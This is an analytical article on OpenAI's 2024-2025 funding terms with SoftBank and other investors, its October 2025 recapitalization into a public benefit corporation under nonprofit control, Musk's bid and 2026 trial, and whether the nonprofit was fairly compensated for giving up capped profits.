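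SoftBank also helped set the $500 billion price as a buyer in the October tender offer. It invested $1.45 billion in OpenAI that month, according to SoftBank Group's *Q2 FY2025 Earnings Results Investor Briefing* (2025). If all of that went on employees' units, SoftBank's average entry valuation across that purchase and the $22.5 billion was about $307 billion, so the higher tender price cost it little.

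SoftBank valued the right in its accounts at less than the $15 billion estimate: $8.0 billion on 30 September 2025 and $12.0 billion on 26 December, when it used the right. Adding the $12.0 billion to the $22.5 billion in cash gives $34.5 billion for 7.5% of OpenAI, or $460 billion for the whole company. The same calculation with the September figure gives about $407 billion. The right was probably worth less in September partly because OpenAI could still have missed the condition, which would have cut the amount SoftBank could invest by more than half.

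The larger gains reported in the press also include SoftBank's other OpenAI holdings. SoftBank reported a gain of $14.6 billion on OpenAI for April to September 2025, of which $6.6 billion came from stakes it already held. Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group's net profit grows fivefold in April-Dec* (2026) puts the gain for April to December at 2,796.5 billion yen, or about $19 billion. By 31 March 2026, after OpenAI had agreed a new round at $730 billion pre-money, SoftBank valued its total investment of $34.6 billion at $79.6 billion (Sharecast News' *SoftBank profits soar to $32bn as OpenAI bet bears fruit* (2026)). These are mostly paper gains, which could shrink if OpenAI's valuation fell.

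OpenAI's other owners, including the nonprofit, bore the cost of the fixed price. By SoftBank's figures, OpenAI issued shares worth $34.5 billion in December and received $22.5 billion for them. In exchange, OpenAI had a funding commitment from March onward that did not depend on its valuation staying high, although for most of that time it could count on only $10 billion of the $22.5 billion.

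## Did the investors' terms force the restructuring?

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, two months before SoftBank's main deadline and about a year before the one in the 2024 notes. It had planned to remove the caps on investors' returns and end the nonprofit's control of the company, but it removed only the caps. The timing fits the idea that investors forced the restructuring, and their terms could explain why OpenAI removed the caps. But those terms are a poor explanation for why the nonprofit kept control, because the 2024 investors had reportedly demanded that its control end.

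### The plan of December 2024

Altman told staff in September 2024 that OpenAI would become a more traditional for-profit company the following year (Hays, 2024, *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*). OpenAI (2024) explained the change publicly on 27 December, writing that in 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence. It said that large companies were now putting hundreds of billions into AI, and that it would again have to raise more than it had imagined. Investors wanted to back it, the company said, but at this scale they "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

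OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would issue ordinary shares and run the business. The nonprofit would no longer control OpenAI. It would get some of the PBC's shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

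The need for ordinary shares does not explain that loss of control, because a nonprofit can control a company with ordinary shareholders if it keeps the right to choose the directors. OpenAI argued that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". Miles Brundage, its former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would leave the PBC too free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

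### Musk's bid and the first ruling

OpenAI had hoped for a fairly simple conversion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025). Musk, who was already suing the company, asked a court in November 2024 to block it. On 10 February 2025, he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion in cash for the nonprofit. Two days later, his lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI's board halted the conversion (Botros, *Elon Musk says he'll withdraw his $97 billion bid*, 2025). The board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was "not for sale" (Metz, 2025). Taylor later testified that the board did not think one person should control the mission, according to Lopatto's trial coverage for The Verge (2026).

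Musk's bid put a public price on the nonprofit's assets shortly before OpenAI was due to value them privately. The board needed that valuation to decide how many shares the nonprofit should get, and Botros cited a Wall Street Journal report that the offer could make the board rethink its figure. The offer equalled 62% of OpenAI's latest valuation of $157 billion, whereas the nonprofit eventually received 26% of the company. That gap doesn't prove that the nonprofit got too little, because Musk's money would also have bought control, which the nonprofit kept. Musk also had a reason to bid high, because he ran a competitor and a higher value for the nonprofit's assets would have left less for OpenAI's investors.

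On 4 March Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the conversion. Musk's main claim was that his donations of about $44 million had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money only for the nonprofit's purpose. He had no written agreement, and the judge called the question a "toss-up" (Lovely, *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*). But she added that if a trust existed, the balance would favour Musk, and she offered a trial as early as that autumn. Musk's own bid had undermined his claim that the conversion would do him irreparable harm (O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), *Federal judge denies Elon Musk’s request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*).

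Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who later signed an open letter against the conversion, told Lovely that the ruling was "a big win for Musk" because the central claim had survived. Lovely pointed out that the attorneys general of California and Delaware undoubtedly had the right to sue, whatever happened to Musk's claim.

### The open letter and the change of plan

The letter Dorff signed, Not for Private Gain (2025), went to both attorneys general in April. Its signatories also included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and ten people who had worked at OpenAI. They argued that no price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control over OpenAI, because the nonprofit existed to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and controlling a leading AI company served that purpose better than money could. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety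 charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

OpenAI had justified the conversion by pointing to investors who wanted a simpler capital structure, but the signatories also saw that it had not explained why this required ending nonprofit control. They wanted OpenAI to keep the caps as well.

On 5 May OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company but kept its plan to remove the caps on investors' returns (OpenAI, 2025). The nonprofit would also become a large shareholder in the new PBC, and everyone would hold ordinary stock. The company said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

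Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also took credit. Her office represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". She had opened a review on 9 October 2024, within days of the funding round. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Jennings's and OpenAI's accounts agree and fit the dates, although she had an interest in claiming the victory and OpenAI had an interest in pleasing officials who could still take it to court. The review had been running for seven months when OpenAI changed course, while the open letter was only weeks old.

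### Did the investors accept the new plan?

SoftBank did so at once, at least in public. Eight days after the announcement, its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, took questions from reporters who thought OpenAI had given up on becoming a for-profit company. In the English transcript *SFTBY Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, he called this a misunderstanding. He said SoftBank's money went into the company that ran the business, and that having a nonprofit above it was not "a wrong direction". He repeated that SoftBank would reduce its commitment if OpenAI missed the year-end deadline. When asked how such a cut would affect joint projects, he said it would not change the relationship.

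Goto had a reason to sound relaxed, because he was speaking to SoftBank's own shareholders about a deal the company had already begun to pay for. But his answer matches SoftBank's published condition, which concerned only the division of profits. A CNBC report carried by NBC DFW described his answer as SoftBank's first public approval of the plan and named Microsoft as the investor still withholding approval.

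It is not publicly known whether the 2024 investors waived or changed their terms. They may not have needed to, because the notes may not have required an end to nonprofit control. OpenAI's April 2025 court filing gives another reason to doubt that there was such a requirement. The filing mentioned only a simpler capital structure, although OpenAI was still defending its plan to end nonprofit control and a contract requiring this would have helped explain the plan. Reuters' sources may have described OpenAI's plan as though all of it were in the contract. But the notes may have included the requirement, and OpenAI's lawyers may have thought it unwise to tell a judge that a charity had promised investors to give up control.

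### What changed in October 2025

The table compares the old structure, the first plan and the result.

| | Capped-profit structure | Plan of December 2024 | Recapitalization of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares, no caps |
| Nonprofit controls the company | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | Shares at a value set by advisers | 26% of the shares, plus a warrant |
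| Directors' duty | The mission comes first | Balance the mission and shareholders' interests | The same balance, but only the mission counts on safety and security |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, worth about $130 billion at the $500 billion valuation. Microsoft held about 27%, or $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested. Current and former employees and the other investors held the remaining 47%, worth about $235 billion. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* the Foundation's promise to spend $25 billion, at first on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI.

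The Foundation's warrant entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would require growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price ends above that level, the more shares the Foundation receives, but OpenAI has not published the formula.

The restructuring also needed Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft negotiated for more than shares. According to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 and continue to receive 20% of OpenAI's revenue until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune (2025)).

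Jennings agreed not to object to the recapitalization in return for several commitments. The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the PBC's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit keeps a safety committee that can stop a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds, and the committee's chair can't sit on the PBC's board. The nonprofit can use the PBC's research, models and staff for its own work. Jennings also gets advance notice of significant governance changes. In its talks with Bonta, OpenAI committed to staying in California, where he would continue to oversee it.

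Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). The board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 is a counterexample, but its aftermath supports Weissman's doubts, because Altman returned and new directors replaced most of those who had ousted him.

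The boards' membership further supports them. At the recapitalization, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the PBC's board, so they would be supervising themselves. The Delaware terms required a second Foundation director to leave the PBC's board within a year, which would still leave six of the eight on both.

Defenders of the restructuring thought the nonprofit's position was secure enough. Delaware senator Chris Coons welcomed a deal that kept the nonprofit in control while giving OpenAI "the flexibility it needs to compete" (Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025)). In a November update, Not for Private Gain contrasted the outcome with OpenAI's original proposal for an entirely separate nonprofit and promised to watch whether OpenAI kept its commitments.

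### Was the nonprofit fairly paid?

Because the nonprofit kept control, OpenAI did not have to pay it for control. The nonprofit did give up its right to all profits above the caps, and the value of that right depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns.

In an invented example, early investors and Microsoft could collect $110 billion between them before the nonprofit got anything. If OpenAI paid out $50 billion over its life, the nonprofit would receive nothing under the old rules and $13 billion with a 26% stake. If it paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would receive $390 billion under the old rules and $130 billion with the stake. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI paid out about $149 billion in total.

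In general, if *C* is the total that other holders can collect under their caps, the nonprofit does better under the old rules once lifetime payouts exceed *C* divided by 0.74, or about 1.35 times *C*. This calculation leaves out the warrant and any later sale of shares. By 2025 *C* was probably far above $110 billion, because OpenAI had sold many more claims and the reported 20% annual increase in some caps would have raised it every year. OpenAI has never published the total, so outsiders can't calculate the break-even point.

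An early OpenAI forecast favours the critics. When OpenAI created the caps in 2019, it wrote that success would generate "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and staff. If that was right, the nonprofit exchanged most of OpenAI's future profits for about a quarter of them, and the warrant would return only part of the difference. The open letter had urged the attorneys general to demand OpenAI's internal estimates of the profits above the caps. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal and said she had focused partly on whether the nonprofit got fair financial treatment, but her announcement contains no valuation of what the nonprofit gave up.

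The best argument for the exchange is that the nonprofit can use shares now, whereas under the old rules it was paid last and might have waited decades for its first payment. Taylor testified that being able to sell shares had let the Foundation fund work such as Alzheimer's research. In May 2026 OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy put the Foundation's assets at roughly $200 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That figure is plausible, since 26% of the $852 billion valuation reached that spring is about $220 billion, before allowing for dilution. The deal gave the nonprofit more if OpenAI was modestly successful, but less if it was spectacularly successful. A charity founded in the belief that AGI would be spectacularly valuable should have found that hard to accept, unless it thought the caps would have risen too high to be reached anyway.

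### The trial of 2026

Musk's case reached a jury in Oakland in late April 2026. Three weeks before the trial, he asked the court to undo the recapitalization, which he had not done when the deal closed. OpenAI (2026) objected that he had known the terms since September 2025 and had done nothing to stop them. It added that Musk's own nonprofit expert, David Schizer, had testified that his concerns were about "earlier" restructurings, not this one.

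After about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case (WNYC, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

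The trial seems to have revealed little about the financing terms. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). His testimony supports the general case for investors but not for any particular condition. Musk's lawyers had told the judge they would not discuss the recapitalization in detail. When one of their expert witnesses did discuss it and the removal of the caps came up, OpenAI asked to show the jury what the attorneys general had concluded. The judge said, "We're in mud" (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026). No exhibit setting out the terms of the 2024 or 2025 round appears to have become public.

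### How much did the terms decide?

The case for investor pressure is strongest on the caps. In spring 2025, missing the deadlines could have cost OpenAI between $16.6 billion and $26.6 billion, three to five times its 2024 loss. The change of plan in May also fits, because OpenAI conceded control, which SoftBank's condition did not mention, but still insisted on replacing the capped claims, which the condition required. Lovely inferred from the refund clause in the 2024 notes that OpenAI had little choice, since a company with better options would be unlikely to agree to it.

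But there is good evidence that OpenAI wanted ordinary shares for its own reasons. The stronger evidence is that it needed them to recruit. OpenAI told the court in April 2025 that all its significant competitors could offer ordinary shares to employees as well as to investors. Altman also told staff about the change before the 2024 investors had paid, but this doesn't prove that the idea was his, because OpenAI was negotiating with those investors in the same month.

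Altman gave another reason in May 2025, writing that the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. This reason is less convincing, because if competition kept profits modest, few investors would reach their caps and removing them would be worth little. Investors who made billions of dollars in funding conditional on the change presumably expected large profits.

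If OpenAI wanted the change anyway, the deadlines may have helped it, because a company that stands to lose $20 billion at the end of the year can press regulators and a reluctant partner to hurry. OpenAI used the investors' terms this way when it cited them in court to defend its plan. But the attorneys general still made it keep nonprofit control, and Microsoft held out for months.

OpenAI was also under less pressure from the investors' terms by the time it finished restructuring. The 2024 investors had little reason to ask for refunds because the valuation had risen, and SoftBank dropped its condition in October, possibly before the recapitalization closed. The terms therefore mattered most in the first half of 2025, when OpenAI was deciding which parts of its plan to keep.

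"Forced" is too strong, because OpenAI would probably have replaced the caps even without the conditions, perhaps a year or two later. It needed far more money than the two rounds provided. It raised $122 billion in early 2026 alone, and investors asked to supply that much would very likely have made the same demand.
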